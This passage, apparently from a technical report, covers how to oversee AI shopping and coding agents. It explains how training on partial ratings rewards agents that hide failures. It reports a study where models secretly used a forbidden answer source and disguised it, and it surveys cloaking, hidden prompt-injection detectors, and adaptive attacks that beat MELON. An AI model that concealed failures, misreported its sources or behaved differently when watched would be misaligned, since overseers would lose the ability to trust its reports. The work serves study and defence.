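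Emmons and colleagues show that even when an assistant hides information, a human who knows its policy and the rules of the game can form calibrated beliefs, meaning that events they consider 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Suppose 20 of every 100 orders carry a handling fee, and an agent's reports mention the fee in only half of those cases. Ninety reports will mention no fee, and ten of those orders will have one. A user who knows that the agent omits half the fees will put the chance of an unmentioned fee at 10 in 90, or 11%, and be right on average. A user who assumes that the agent mentions every fee will wrongly put the chance at zero.

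The human doesn't need to know the agent's exact policy, but does need an accurate sense of how likely different policies are. Even this condition is hard to meet when the agent is built on a language model, since its developer can't fully predict how it will behave in a new situation.

### What training on ratings rewards

The assistants in these games share the human's goals from the start, whereas real developers have to try to instil such goals, often through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare examples of a model's behaviour, software learns to predict their preferences, and the model is trained towards behaviour that the software predicts people will rate highly. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when the raters see only part of the behaviour.

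In the first example, an agent earns 1 point for installing a graphics driver and can then try to install CUDA. It gains another 10 points if this succeeds and loses 5 if it fails. The rater sees only a log. The agent can add a command that keeps error messages out of the log, but if it hides a failure this way, it loses an extra r points because people dislike concealment.

If the installation fails openly, the rater sees a total of 1 − 5 = −4. If the agent hides the failure, the log shows the driver and nothing about CUDA. The rater then has to guess whether the agent stopped after the driver, for a total of 1, or hid a failure, for a total of −4 − r. If h is the probability the rater gives to a hidden failure, the log appears to be worth 1 − h(5 + r). The hidden failure therefore gets a better rating than the open one when

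1 − h(5 + r) > −4, or h < 5 / (5 + r).

With r = 1, the threshold is 5/6, or about 83%. A rater who is 80% sure that the agent concealed a failure still rates the silent log at −3.8, slightly above the honest log's −4.

If the installation succeeds half the time, honest logging is worth 3.5 points on average and hiding errors is worth 3. But a rater with h = 50% will value honest logging at 3.5 and hiding errors at 4.5, so training will favour hiding errors.

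Raters can be too suspicious. If the installation rarely works, the agent should stop after the driver and not attempt it. But a very suspicious rater may take the lack of log output for a hidden failure, and training can then favour a pointless attempt with full logging to show that the agent is hiding nothing.

In a second, fuller example of the same dilemma, an agent installs the programming language Python, which earns 1 point, and can then try to install a package called NumPy. Success earns 5 points and failure loses 1. Normal logging records only errors, so a successful NumPy installation looks the same as no attempt. The agent can also produce a long log that proves success, which carries a 1-point penalty for the reader. The table gives average values when the NumPy installation succeeds half the time.

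| What the agent does | True value | Value to a trusting rater | Value to a sceptical rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installs with normal logging | 3.0 | 2.75 | 0.75 |
| Installs with a long log | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Stops after Python | 1.0 | 5.5 | 1.5 |

Neither rater prefers the best option. The trusting rater is 90% confident that silence means success, so rewards the agent for doing nothing, while the sceptical rater is only 10% confident of this and rewards the long log.

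Lang and colleagues call the two problems deceptive inflation, in which the agent makes its work look better than it is, and overjustification, in which it sacrifices real value to make a good impression. They prove that if the same behaviour always produces the same observation, any policy that training on ratings settles on must show at least one of these problems unless it is truly optimal. The proof assumes that the learning system treats the ratings as if the raters had seen everything.

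If the system instead takes account of what raters see and believe, it can sometimes avoid both problems. Lang and colleagues tried this in four toy simulations with an artificial rater, and the agent found the best policy in three. One of those successes was partly luck, because the ratings did not contain enough information to determine the right answer. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) develops the idea of treating a rating as a judgment of what the rater believed had happened. In its example, some raters watching a video of a simulated robot hand thought it was grasping a ball when it was only in front of the ball, so they rewarded the wrong movement.

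This correction requires knowing what raters believe, and those beliefs may not be stable. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) secretly swapped people's stated preferences between pieces of text, and 91% of the swaps went unnoticed. In a separate experiment, the training signal lost half its strength when between a sixth and a third of the preference labels were wrong. The usual measure of accuracy barely changed, so a developer relying on it might not notice the damage.

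Raters can also misjudge later consequences, such as a kettle breaking after a month. *RLHS* (2025) treats this as a separate problem, because seeing everything the agent did would not solve it.

### Tests on trained models

Experiments on language models support part of this theory. Wen and colleagues (2024) found that training on human feedback taught models to mislead the people judging them. Lang and colleagues and Emmons and colleagues both cite this work.

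*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested three small models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. In one task, the models answered questions by searching for information, but they could also access a forbidden source of correct answers. At first, they used it for fewer than 1% of questions. After training that rewarded only correct final answers, they used it for almost every question, but they presented the result as an ordinary search finding in just 5% to 15% of cases.

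The researchers then added a monitor, a second model that read the full record of the agent's work and quoted evidence of deception. A third model checked these accusations, and the agent lost reward for each one that the third model upheld. The monitor kept learning as the agent changed. Use of the forbidden source fell to about zero for all three agent models, and they answered 38% to 47% of questions correctly without it. With a monitor that did not learn, the agent models still used the source for 25% to 97% of questions.

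The monitor's evidence had to come from the record. When the researchers stopped checking that its quotations appeared there, the agent went back to using the forbidden source almost constantly. In a shopping task, the full method led to successful purchases without restricted tools in 67% to 86% of cases, compared with at most 2% after training on outcomes alone.

A role-playing task gave less consistent results. Training on outcomes raised the deception rate from 88% to 93% in Google's Gemma 3 4B, but lowered it from 69% to 31% in Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, the largest of the three models. The paper's statement that this training drove deception to nearly 100% on all tasks is therefore too strong. The three models are also much smaller than those used in commercial agents.

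A monitor of this kind lets the evaluator see what the agent did, but it would not necessarily expose a false web page. It would read the same false stock notice in the agent's record and would probably agree that the $39 kettle was the right choice. That would protect the agent from unfair blame, but the user would still overpay.

### Adding a dishonest website

A deceptive website breaks several assumptions of these models. Its operator doesn't share the user's goal, and the overseer may not know that the operator is involved. Lang and colleagues also assume that the agent observes the true state of the world, so their model doesn't cover an agent that has read a false page.

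The following calculation extrapolates from the File Deletion Game by adding a dishonest party, and is not a result from Garber and colleagues. Suppose the code's supplier labels a fraction d of the modern code as legacy. The assistant believes the labels, and the user does too at first.

If the assistant reports the label and waits, a user with version 1.0 approves everything labelled legacy. That yields 3 for real legacy code, but −5 for the fraction d of modern code with a false label. A user with version 2.0 approves only code labelled modern, which yields 5 for the remaining fraction, 1 − d. The average payoff is

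(3 − 5d + 5(1 − d)) / 4 = 2 − 2.5d.

If the assistant instead runs everything labelled legacy and asks about the rest, the average is (3 − 5d − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75 − 1.25d.

| Arrangement | No false labels | Half of modern code mislabelled | All modern code mislabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant waits and reports nothing | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Assistant runs code labelled legacy and asks about the rest | 1.75 | 1.125 | 0.5 |
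| Assistant reports the label and the user trusts it | 2 | 0.75 | −0.5 |
| Assistant reports the label and the user knows how often it is false | 2 | 1.125 | 1 |

Full reporting goes from the best arrangement to the worst, because an honest assistant passes on the false label and the user acts on it. A user who gets no report stays cautious and avoids the crash. The report becomes useful again once the user knows how often labels are false. This is consistent with Emmons and colleagues' finding that calibrated beliefs depend on knowing the rules of the game as well as the assistant's policy. On the real web, those rules would have to include how often sites deceive agents, and nobody has a reliable figure for that.

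Suppose agents' own mistakes spoil 2% of purchases and false pages spoil another 1%. An overseer who doesn't know that sites can deceive agents will blame the agent for all of these failures and be wrong in a third of cases. Seeing more failures won't correct the error, because the overseer in effect gives deception a probability of zero, and Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating beliefs on evidence, can't raise that probability. Each new bad purchase will look like more evidence that the agent is unreliable.

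## Comparing what agents and people are served

An overseer who suspects that a site misleads agents can run a differential test, changing only the visitor's identity and comparing the results. For example, the overseer could open a shop's page for a kettle several times with the real agent and several times with an ordinary browser. If the shop treats both alike, an agent's copy should differ from a browser's copy no more than two browser copies differ from each other.

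### The procedure

1. Follow the steps in the agent's log to the page in question, because a shop may alter only its later pages.
2. Open the page with the actual agent and with an ordinary browser, at the same moment and from the same area, after clearing the cookies of both.
3. Repeat this at least five times.
4. From each visit, save the server's response, the input that the harness gave the model, and a screenshot.
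5. Remove variation that has nothing to do with the visitor's identity, such as session codes and clock times.
6. Compare the text, links, prices and screenshots.
7. Read the differences that remain, and repeat the test on pages where they could affect a decision.

The test needs the actual agent because a script that uses the agent's name lacks its network address and behaviour. The name may also be the wrong one. In the canary experiment by Seiden and colleagues, for example, Anthropic's Claude repeated text that the test sites had served to Brave's search crawler.

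Keeping the location constant is difficult when the agent runs in a company's cloud, because its data-centre address helps identify it. The auditor can add a third visitor, an ordinary browser in a data centre in the same region. If that browser also receives a higher price, the shop is probably responding to the network rather than to the agent.

Removing expected variation can also remove the evidence an auditor is looking for, so the auditor should keep the discarded material and check it separately. For example, TIME's pages for AI crawlers contained a bank's sponsored questions and answers, which a filter for advertisements would have deleted. Comparisons of trackers are especially noisy. In *Beyond the Landing Page*, only about half of the tracking organisations that agents encountered also appeared when people visited the same pages, but this difference need not be a sign of cloaking.

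Pages may also change while the test is running. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025), a study of how news sites treat AI crawlers, made control visits before and after its main test and dropped any site that responded differently to the two. Of those that remained, 16.9% of reputable news sites and 9.8% of misinformation sites refused both of the Anthropic crawler names tested. Dropping unstable sites works for a study of refusals, but it would exclude any shop that updates its prices often, so for shops it is better to measure the ordinary variation and allow for it.

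### Origins in search-engine cloaking

The method comes from efforts to catch sites that deceived search engines. *Detecting Cloaking in Web Pages* (2006) describes a talk by Baoning Wu of Lehigh University, who explained that a search engine cannot reliably detect cloaking from a single copy of a page. It needs one copy from its crawler and another from a browser.

*Cloak of Visibility* (Invernizzi, Thomas and colleagues, 2016) examined ten cloaking packages sold on underground forums for $167 to $13,188. One package came with a list of 51.7 million network addresses whose visitors it was meant to deceive, including those of security companies, universities and hosting providers. Two packages recorded visitors and treated anyone who returned within 24 hours as a crawler.

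To detect such sites, the researchers visited each address 33 times, three times with each of 11 profiles. Each profile used desktop Chrome, Android Chrome or a simple program that ran no scripts, and connected from Google, a cloud provider, a home or a mobile network. Software then compared the visible text, page structure, images, network requests, screenshots and topics. For each measure, it also divided the difference between profiles by the difference among one profile's visits, so that a news page would not look suspicious just because its headlines had changed.

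The researchers trained and tested a classifier on 94,946 addresses, 75,079 from popular sites they presumed honest and 19,867 from counterfeit luxury shops. It detected 82.0% of the shops and wrongly flagged 0.9% of the popular sites. Its overall accuracy of 95.5% overstates how well it detected the shops, because a program that called every site honest would have scored 79%.

Many false alarms occurred because a site had changed between visits or a page had not finished loading. The misses occurred because many of the shops returned errors at random, so one profile's three visits differed as much as visits by different profiles. The real error rates were probably lower, because some of the shops did not cloak and a few popular sites carried advertisements that cloaked without the site operators' knowledge.

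No single measure was enough. Page structure worked best alone, but leaving out screenshots from the full set caused the most extra misses.

The researchers then applied the classifier to search results and advertisements for products that scammers favour. It flagged 11.7% of Google's search results for luxury goods and 4.9% of Google's advertisements for weight-loss products and mobile apps. These rates are ten years old and come from search terms chosen to find cloaking, so they do not measure how common cloaking is on the web today.

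These sites showed a clean page to the machine and a scam to the person. Cloaking for agents does the reverse, showing the clean page to people and the deceptive one to the agent. An auditor can therefore get the clean page with any ordinary browser, but it is harder to visit as an agent that the site targets.

### Newer tools

Phishing sites, which imitate real companies to steal passwords, also hide from automated checks. *PhishParrot* (Nakano, Koide and Chiba, 2025) describes a system that chooses a disguise for each site. It first makes a simple visit and records the site's registration details, network traffic and page structure. It then searches a database of past visits to similar sites for up to five that reached the phishing page and five that did not. A language model reads these examples and proposes a browser, country and network type. The system visits again with that disguise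 and passes the page to a separate phishing detector.

Nakano and colleagues tested 32,487 suspicious addresses over 21 days in March 2025, and the model proposed 91 different profiles. One detector's accuracy was 58.9% with a standard crawler in a US data centre, 64.4% with a randomly chosen user profile, and 92.7% with the profiles the model proposed, so most of the gain came from matching the profile to the site.

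Cloaking explains why a crawler misses phishing pages, but it doesn't explain the part of the improvement that came from fewer false alarms. With the standard crawler, the detector flagged 48% of the harmless addresses as phishing, compared with 10% with PhishParrot. Some labels may also be wrong, because they came from VirusTotal, which combines about 90 antivirus engines and can itself miss well-hidden sites.

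Zychlinski suggests using crawlers like PhishParrot against sites that cloak for agents. PhishParrot needed several hundred labelled examples before it could start, and a version for agents would need examples of sites that deceive agents. PhishParrot also doesn't compare the hidden page it finds with the ordinary one, so an auditor would still have to do that.

Simpler tools already check whether websites treat AI visitors differently. tirith_core's *cloaking.rs*, the published code of one such check, requests a page under six names, including Chrome, ClaudeBot, ChatGPT-User and PerplexityBot. It removes scripts, styling and some security codes, then compares each copy with Chrome's by counting the characters in words that appear more often in one than in the other. If the count exceeds ten for any copy, it reports cloaking with high severity.

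This check could catch a site like the one SPLX built, which switched pages according to the visitor's declared name. But it makes only one request per name, so it cannot measure how much a page normally varies between requests. In running text, it counts a price change from $39 to $44 as 6 characters and does not flag it, but it counts a clock change from 10:31:52 to 10:33:20 as 16 and triggers an alert. The tool also does not check whether the server returned an error, so it would report an open refusal with a short explanation as cloaking.

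Changing only the declared name misses sites that use other signals. Invernizzi and colleagues reported in their presentation of the 2016 study that traditional checks of network address, declared name and referring page accounted for only about a fifth of the cloaking. squirrelscan's *Cloaking*, the documentation for a website-auditing tool, describes a more selective test for site owners. The tool revisits a few suspicious pages, such as recently changed ones or those without links from the rest of the site, under both its own name and that of Google's crawler. This could help owners discover pages that an intruder has added, but owners who cloak deliberately have no reason to run the test.

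### Separating cloaking from ordinary variation

With several visits per identity, an auditor can calculate whether the agent's pages differ from the browser's by more than chance would explain. First, software gives each pair of pages a difference score, from 0 for identical pages to 1 for completely different ones. Five visits per identity give 25 pairs with one page from each identity and 20 pairs in which both pages come from the same identity. The test statistic is

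T = mean difference between identities − mean difference within identities.

If the shop ignores identity, T should be close to zero, however much the page changes from visit to visit.

A permutation test shows how surprising a particular value of T would be if identity made no difference. In that case, any five of the ten pages could equally well have been the agent's. Software relabels the pages in each of the 252 ways to choose five from ten and recalculates T each time. The p-value is the share of these relabelings that give a T at least as large as the real one.

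Suppose the browser always receives a price of $39 for the kettle, while the agent sometimes receives a false price of $44. A pair of pages scores 1 if the prices differ and 0 if they match.

| Agent visits with the false price | Mean difference between identities | Mean difference within identities | T | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 2/252, or 0.8% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 12/252, or 4.8% |
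| 3 of 5 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 42/252, or 17% |

With five visits each, the p-value cannot fall below 2/252, because swapping all the labels gives the same T as the real labelling. If the shop shows the agent a false price on only three of its five visits, the test does not reach the usual 5% threshold.

The calculation assumes that the two sets of visits differ only in the visitor's identity. If the agent made all its visits in the morning and the browser made all of its visits in the evening, an afternoon price rise would produce the smallest possible p-value. Simultaneous visits prevent this. If the price may change during the test, the auditor should also swap labels only within each simultaneous pair. With five pairs, there are only 2<sup>5</sup> = 32 arrangements, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/32, or 6%. Eight pairs bring it back to 0.8%.

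*Beyond the Landing Page* uses the same idea on a larger scale. The researchers randomly reversed the sign of each site's average difference 10,000 times to see how often chance produced a result as large as theirs. They also corrected for running many tests.

An auditor who checks many pages needs a similar correction. Among 1,000 honest pages, a threshold of 0.8% would produce up to eight false alarms. To keep the chance of any false alarm below 5%, a standard correction requires a p-value below 0.005% for each page. A test with nine visits per identity can produce a p-value that low, but a test with five cannot.

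A small p-value shows that what the shop serves depends on who is visiting. It doesn't show that the shop is dishonest, because a site that openly gives agents Markdown copies would produce the smallest possible p-value every time.

### How many visits catch a site that cloaks occasionally

Some sites alter only part of their traffic. Invernizzi and colleagues found one that sent every second visitor to a large retailer through a link that earned the site a commission. If a site alters a fraction q of an agent's visits at random, the chance that n visits all receive the ordinary page is (1 − q)<sup>n</sup>. The chance of catching at least one altered page is therefore

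1 − (1 − q)<sup>n</sup>.

If a site alters 20% of visits (q = 0.2), an auditor who makes ten visits (n = 10) has an 89% chance of catching it (1 − 0.8<sup>10</sup>). The chance is 67% with five visits and 99% with 21. If the site alters only 1% of visits, ten visits would miss it about 90% of the time, and the auditor would need 299 visits for a 95% chance of catching it.

Receiving an altered page does not prove that the site targets agents. Suppose two of the agent's ten visits return a false price and none of the browser's ten visits do. The permutation test gives a p-value of 47%, because two altered pages would often fall in the same group by chance. The auditor then has to judge the altered pages by their content. A page that addresses AI agents and asks for a password is strong evidence even if it appears only once.

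The formula also assumes that visits are independent. A shop could copy the old packages' rule about returning visitors and show its false page only on an agent's first visit each day. Nine of ten visits made on the same day would then add nothing. The auditor can avoid this by spreading the visits over several days and network addresses, sending the agent and the browser together each time.

### Why most alerts in a large survey would be false

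Even an accurate test produces mostly false alarms when cloaking is rare. Suppose 1 page in 1,000 cloaks for agents, and a test catches 95% of those pages but wrongly flags 1% of the others. Among 100,000 pages, 100 cloak, and the test catches 95 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 other pages, so about 9% of its 1,094 alerts are real.

The true rate could be much lower. If cloaking for agents were as rare as prompt injection, which Khodayari and colleagues found on about eight pages per million, only about one alert in 1,300 would be real.

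Repeating the test on flagged pages helps when chance caused the false alarms. A second test with the same error rates would then leave about 90 real alerts and 10 false ones. But many false alarms have lasting causes, such as an openly simplified page for bots. These alarms would recur every time, so someone has to read those pages.

Grouping similar alerts can reduce the work of reviewing them. Khodayari and colleagues grouped 31,206 keyword matches by wording and position, so two reviewers could label many copies of one text together. About half of the matches were real prompt injections.

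The problem is smaller when an overseer already has reason to suspect a particular shop. If a strange purchase and a saved page raise the chance of cloaking to 1 in 10 before the test, an alert from the same test is right about 91% of the time. The test is therefore more useful for investigating incidents than for searching the whole web.

### Comparing the visible page with the model's input

Comparing what different visitors receive does not reveal hidden text that a site serves to everyone. To find it, an auditor can take a single response and compare the text that the harness gave the model with the text a person could read. The auditor gets the second text by rendering the page as an image and running text recognition on it. Subtracting the visible words from the model's input leaves the words that only the model received.

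*PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) automates this comparison for PDFs and web pages. It first looks for passages that resemble any of ten typical phrases, such as "give a positive review". It then draws the small area of the page where each suspicious passage should appear and reads it with text recognition. If words from the passage are missing from the image, it raises an alert. Because it checks whether the text is visible, not how it was hidden, it can detect white text, tiny text and text behind a picture in the same way.

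PhantomLint found the hidden instructions in all 26 documents that Murray made to represent different hiding methods. It also found at least part of the hidden text in each of 113 real documents, mostly CVs and research papers, and raised no alert about six documents with visible instructions. Among 3,257 papers accepted by the ICML conference in 2025, it raised three alerts (0.09%), all false. Two came from papers where text recognition had failed on non-English letters, and the third from a paper with a long passage in a deliberately tiny font.

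The perfect detection rate probably overstates how well the program would handle unfamiliar attacks, because Murray found many of the real documents by searching Google for phrases much like those the program looks for. An instruction with unusual wording might never reach the image check. The program is also slow, taking an average of 68 seconds per conference paper on a 2021 laptop.

The false-alarm rate also does not carry over to shops. Research papers contain little legitimate hidden text, while ordinary web pages have it in closed menus, unopened tabs and labels for screen readers. For example, a button that shows only a picture of a basket may have the label "Cart", which appears nowhere in the image. Subtraction alone would flag all of this text. PhantomLint's phrase filter should discard most of it, since "Cart" does not resemble an instruction to an AI. However, Murray did not measure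 false alarms on a large set of ordinary web pages.

On web pages, PhantomLint checks only the text between tags, so it misses comments, alt text and ARIA labels. If the agent reads the accessibility tree, an auditor has to compare that tree with the rendered image of the page. Opening the menus and scrolling through the whole page first would remove many harmless differences, so the auditor could focus on hidden text that gives instructions or contradicts what is on the screen.

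Another approach looks for signs of concealment in the file itself. For *CrackedPDFs*, Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026) generated 29,322 PDFs from 4,983 base documents. About a third contained hidden instructions, and they paired these with harmless files made from the same documents so that a detector could not succeed by recognising a particular layout. Their detector used both the words and features such as invisible text and off-page positions.

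In a test on 973 pairs of files, each made up of a file with a hidden instruction and a harmless twin, it always gave the file with the instruction a higher suspicion score. When it judged each file separately against a single cut-off, it was right 95.9% of the time. The second figure is more relevant to an auditor, who usually has a suspicious file but no harmless twin to compare it with.

A simpler detector that used only the words scored perfectly but failed checks for shortcuts, apparently because it had learned traces of how the researchers made the files. Thienpreecha and Subramanian caution that their own detector was also tested on artificial files, so its results do not show that it would work as well on real ones.

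The auditor can also do the reverse and remove the model's input from the visible text to find what the agent missed. This might be the word "refurbished" in a product photograph, or a handling fee further down the page than the harness passed on. Such omissions can explain a bad purchase even when there was no hidden instruction.

Auditors need to compare a page's full text with its visible text, and also to compare the page agents receive with the one people receive. The first comparison would have missed the request for a secret key in Zychlinski's demonstration, because the request was in plain view on the agent's page, but the second would have revealed it.

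### Where comparison fails

Logged-in pages often have no equivalent to compare them with, because the user's account has its own order history, offers and delivery address, and a browser without that account legitimately receives a different page. An auditor can create two test accounts with the same history, give one to the agent and one to a person, and swap the accounts halfway through. This shows how the shop treats similar customers, but it cannot reproduce the page that a particular user's agent received.

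Invernizzi and colleagues proposed moving the comparison to the visitor's own browser. A search engine would add a short summary of the page its crawler received to each link, and the browser would warn the user if the page that loaded was very different. An agent's harness could similarly send the user's browser a summary of each page the agent read. The researchers recognised that frequently updated pages could trigger false warnings, that small changes could go undetected, and that summaries must not reveal private content.

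Some pages can't be loaded again. A login code expires, an item sells out, or a checkout page disappears after the order. Repeating a purchase may also place a second order. For these pages, the auditor has to rely on what the harness saved at the time. The auditor can still compare the saved input with the screenshot from that visit, but can't go back and collect the version a person would have received.

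If an auditor always uses the same addresses, a dishonest shop can also learn to recognise them and serve both visitors the ordinary page. Measuring tools can change a page's behaviour too. In *Beyond the Landing Page*, scripts requested information about the computer's graphics hardware on 44.8% of pages when an automation program launched the browser, compared with 1.3% after an ordinary launch. The two set-ups also differed in how they imitated human behaviour, but the researchers suspect that scripts were checking for bots.

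Disguising automated visitors is unreliable because, as Fayolle and colleagues found, disguises often make them easier to detect. A better test is to compare pages during a customer's real purchase. The agent's harness saves each page, and the customer's ordinary browser requests the public product page at the same moment, so the shop has no separate auditor to recognise. However, this doubles the number of requests, and the customer has to agree to share some of the pages' contents.

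Finally, a comparison cannot detect a lie that the site shows to everyone. If a shop falsely lists its $29 kettle as out of stock, the agent and the browser receive the same notice and T is zero. Finding the lie requires information from outside the page, such as the manufacturer's stock list or an attempt to order the kettle.

### Checks from several places

Certificate authorities, the organisations that issue web certificates, already use comparison as a routine safeguard. A certificate lets a browser confirm that it has reached the right site. Before issuing one, the authority checks that the applicant controls the address, for example by looking for a code the applicant has placed there. An attacker who diverts internet traffic near the authority can redirect this check to their own server, while everyone else still reaches the real site.

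CA/Browser Forum (2024), the industry body that sets the rules, proposed requiring certificate authorities to repeat the check from several networks, so that an attacker would have to divert traffic in several places at once. According to *Clarification on multiple RIR requirement for MPIC* (Bonjean, 2026), authorities have had to use at least three remote locations since March 15, 2026, and these must fall within the regions of at least two internet address registries. The minimum rises to four locations in June 2026 and five in December, according to SwissSign, a certificate authority.

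SSLInsights' *What Is MPIC (Multi-Perspective Issuance Corroboration) and Why Does It Matter?* explains that the rule requires only a minimum number of locations to return matching results, which allows for ordinary network faults. If too few match, the authority refuses the certificate.

Certificate checks are easier than comparing shop pages because the code is either present or absent, whereas two genuine copies of a product page may differ in dozens of ways. The remote checks also vary the visitor's location but not the kind of visitor. If a shop recognises an agent by its behaviour, running that agent from five countries would produce five copies of the same false page.

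A shopping service could still adapt the rule for expensive purchases. Before paying, it could request the public product page from several networks, as the agent and as an ordinary browser, and compare only the price, mandatory fees and delivery date. If too few copies matched the page the agent had used, the service would pause the purchase and show the user the conflicting versions.

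## Re-running the agent with one thing changed

Comparing pages can show that a shop gave the agent a different page than it gave people, but not whether the difference changed what the agent did. Suppose the agent's copy of a product page contained a hidden sentence recommending a $39 kettle, and the agent bought that kettle. The agent might have chosen it anyway because it had good reviews. To find out, an overseer can return the agent to the moment before the choice, remove the sentence and let the agent choose again.

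### How a re-run works

The harness restores the recorded state, including the model version, the conversation so far, the tool descriptions and the saved page. The overseer then changes one input. Removing the hidden sentence tests its effect. Replacing the saved page with the one a person received tests every difference between the two pages at once, which helps when nobody knows which difference matters. Withholding the user's request tests whether the page alone can produce the action.

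A single re-run proves little, because a model can respond differently to the same input. The overseer needs several runs with the change and several without it. *ReplayRCA* (2026), a method for diagnosing agents' failures, includes runs without the change. Its software restores the environment, repeats the agent's original action and lets the agent continue. If the outcome still differs from the original, the cause is chance or a faulty restoration.

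Suppose the agent buys the $39 kettle in 18 of 20 runs with the sentence and in 3 of 20 without it. A gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. If those rates are accurate, 90 of every 100 runs with the sentence end in that purchase, and at most 15 of those 90 would have ended in it without the sentence. The disputed purchase therefore probably depended on the sentence, though the re-runs can't prove it.

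A replacement also has to go in the same place as the original. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) reports that moving identical false statements between models' own earlier reasoning and other parts of their input, such as tool results, changed the models' rate of explicit correction by 23 to 93 percentage points.

### MELON

*MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses the re-run as a live defence against prompt injection. At each step, it runs the model a second time with the same web pages and other tool results, but replaces the user's request with a neutral instruction to summarise the content and carry out any instructions in it.

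MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request masked. It stops the agent when one of its tool calls closely matches any call the masked run has made so far. If the user asked the agent to buy a kettle and both runs try to email a password to a stranger, the instruction to send the email probably came from a web page. MELON keeps the masked run's earlier calls because, without the user's task to do, the masked run may follow a planted instruction sooner.

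Zhu and colleagues tested MELON on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel and banking tasks. The table shows the results for OpenAI's GPT-4o.

| | No defence | MELON |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded, average of four types | 16.06% | 0.24% |
| Attacks that succeeded, strongest type | 51.03% | 0.95% |
| Tasks completed with no attack | 80.41% | 68.04% |
| Tasks completed under the strongest type | 54.05% | 32.91% |

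The researchers had to compare the model's actions instead of its wording. When they compared its whole replies, the strongest attack succeeded 17.33% of the time, because the two runs often made the same tool call but described it differently.

MELON roughly doubles the number of model calls. It also raised false alarms on 9 of 97 harmless tasks. In all nine, the user had asked the agent to follow instructions from an outside source, such as a to-do list on a website. Zhu and colleagues consider such tasks genuine risks, but MELON would still have stopped the task for a user whose list was harmless.

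Of 66 attacks that MELON missed across three models, 48 worked through the agent's written answer, for example by persuading the user to buy something expensive, so there was no tool call to compare. The method could also miss a hidden sentence that only changes which kettle the agent buys, since the agent has no reason to buy a kettle in the masked run.

*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) later tested MELON against attackers who knew how it worked and could revise their text after each failure. With up to 200 attempts per case, the attackers succeeded in 50 of 61 cases on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, although MELON had stopped every fixed attack in the same sample. The original paper calls MELON "provable", but the proof assumes that masked runs match attacks more closely than harmless actions. An attacker who can revise the text can look for wording that breaks this assumption.

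### Tracing an action to the text behind it

AttriGuard, a defence from He and colleagues, keeps the user's request and weakens the outside text instead. A model rewrites "You should send the report" as a statement that the text says the report should be sent. The software then asks the agent for its next action again, keeping its earlier actions unchanged so that the two runs cannot diverge before that point. If the tool call proposed in the first run doesn't appear in the second, or appears with meaningfully different details, AttriGuard blocks it.

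On AgentDojo, AttriGuard stopped all the fixed attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Attackers who could revise their text succeeded in 4 of 61 cases with Gemini and 6 of 61 with Llama. With Gemini, the defence increased the average task time from 11.5 to 32.4 seconds.

These tests excluded attacks that work only through the agent's written answer, which made up the largest group of attacks that MELON missed. The rewriting is also meant to preserve facts, so it would probably keep a false notice that the $29 kettle is out of stock. The agent would then choose the $39 kettle in both runs, and AttriGuard would allow the purchase.

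*Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) raises a more basic objection. If a user asks an agent to pay Alice and the agent looks up her account number with a banking tool, the tool's result has to influence the payment, even though the user chose the recipient. The researchers built 24 such cases and changed only whether the needed detail came from the user or from a legitimate tool. They scored each action with a measure that removes one source at a time to estimate how much the action depends on it. Getting the detail from the tool made all 24 authorised actions look more like attacks. On average, it changed the score more than switching to an action the user had not authorised.

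When the researchers tested AttriGuard on these constructed cases, it blocked 113 of 240 authorised actions and 87 of 240 unauthorised ones, a difference that could be due to chance. It did better in complete runs of 14 ordinary tasks. When outside text conflicted with the user's request, the unauthorised outcome occurred in 17 of 70 runs without AttriGuard and 2 of 70 with it. A re-run can therefore show what influenced an action, but the overseer still has to judge whether that influence was legitimate. For example, an agent choosing a kettle should be influenced by the price but not by a reviewer's instruction to AI shoppers.

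After a long task goes wrong, an overseer may also need to know which step to examine. In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) gives the example of a support agent that reads a planted instruction, decides to issue a refund and then issues it. Issuing the refund only carries out the earlier decision. Shah's software makes the agent choose again many times at each step and identifies the last step at which a new choice still changes the outcome.

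The alternative to re-running the agent is to ask a model to read the log and name the faulty step. Shah reports that this approach is right only about 14% of the time on a standard benchmark. But Shah tested the re-run method only on artificial cases with a known cause. In one case, two steps jointly caused the failure, and the software correctly gave them nearly equal shares of the blame, 0.44 and 0.45.

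### Tasks that differ only in a sign of testing

The same design can show whether a model behaves differently when it thinks it is being tested. In *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) gave chat models 20 tasks, each in three versions. The versions described the request as part of a safety evaluation, a message from a live user, or a standalone request. Burnat and Davidson also wrote each task in two ways to measure how much ordinary rewording affects the answers. The table shows the results for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, a small open model.

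| How the prompt described the request | Refused | Gave harmful help |
|---|---|---|
| Safety evaluation | 59.3% | 3.6% |
| Live user | 55.0% | 7.1% |
| Standalone request | 47.5% | 6.4% |

The model gave harmful help half as often when the prompt described an evaluation as when it described a live user. Both descriptions made the model refuse more often than the neutral version did, which a two-way comparison would have missed. Three other small or medium-sized models showed the opposite pattern, refusing 9 to 20 percentage points more often when the prompt mentioned a live user. However, the contrast between model families largely disappeared when a second model judged the answers. The study is more useful as a demonstration of the method than as a measurement of any model.

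The UK AI Security Institute has used a larger version of this design to study misbehaviour in simulated workplaces. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) varied 12 features of 11 scenarios randomly and independently, so they could estimate every feature's effect from the same data. They collected more than 600,000 samples from 23 models. One feature was whether the scenario implied that people would review the AI's actions. It was not among those with the largest effects, which included conflicts between the AI's goals and people's, and instructions to act independently.

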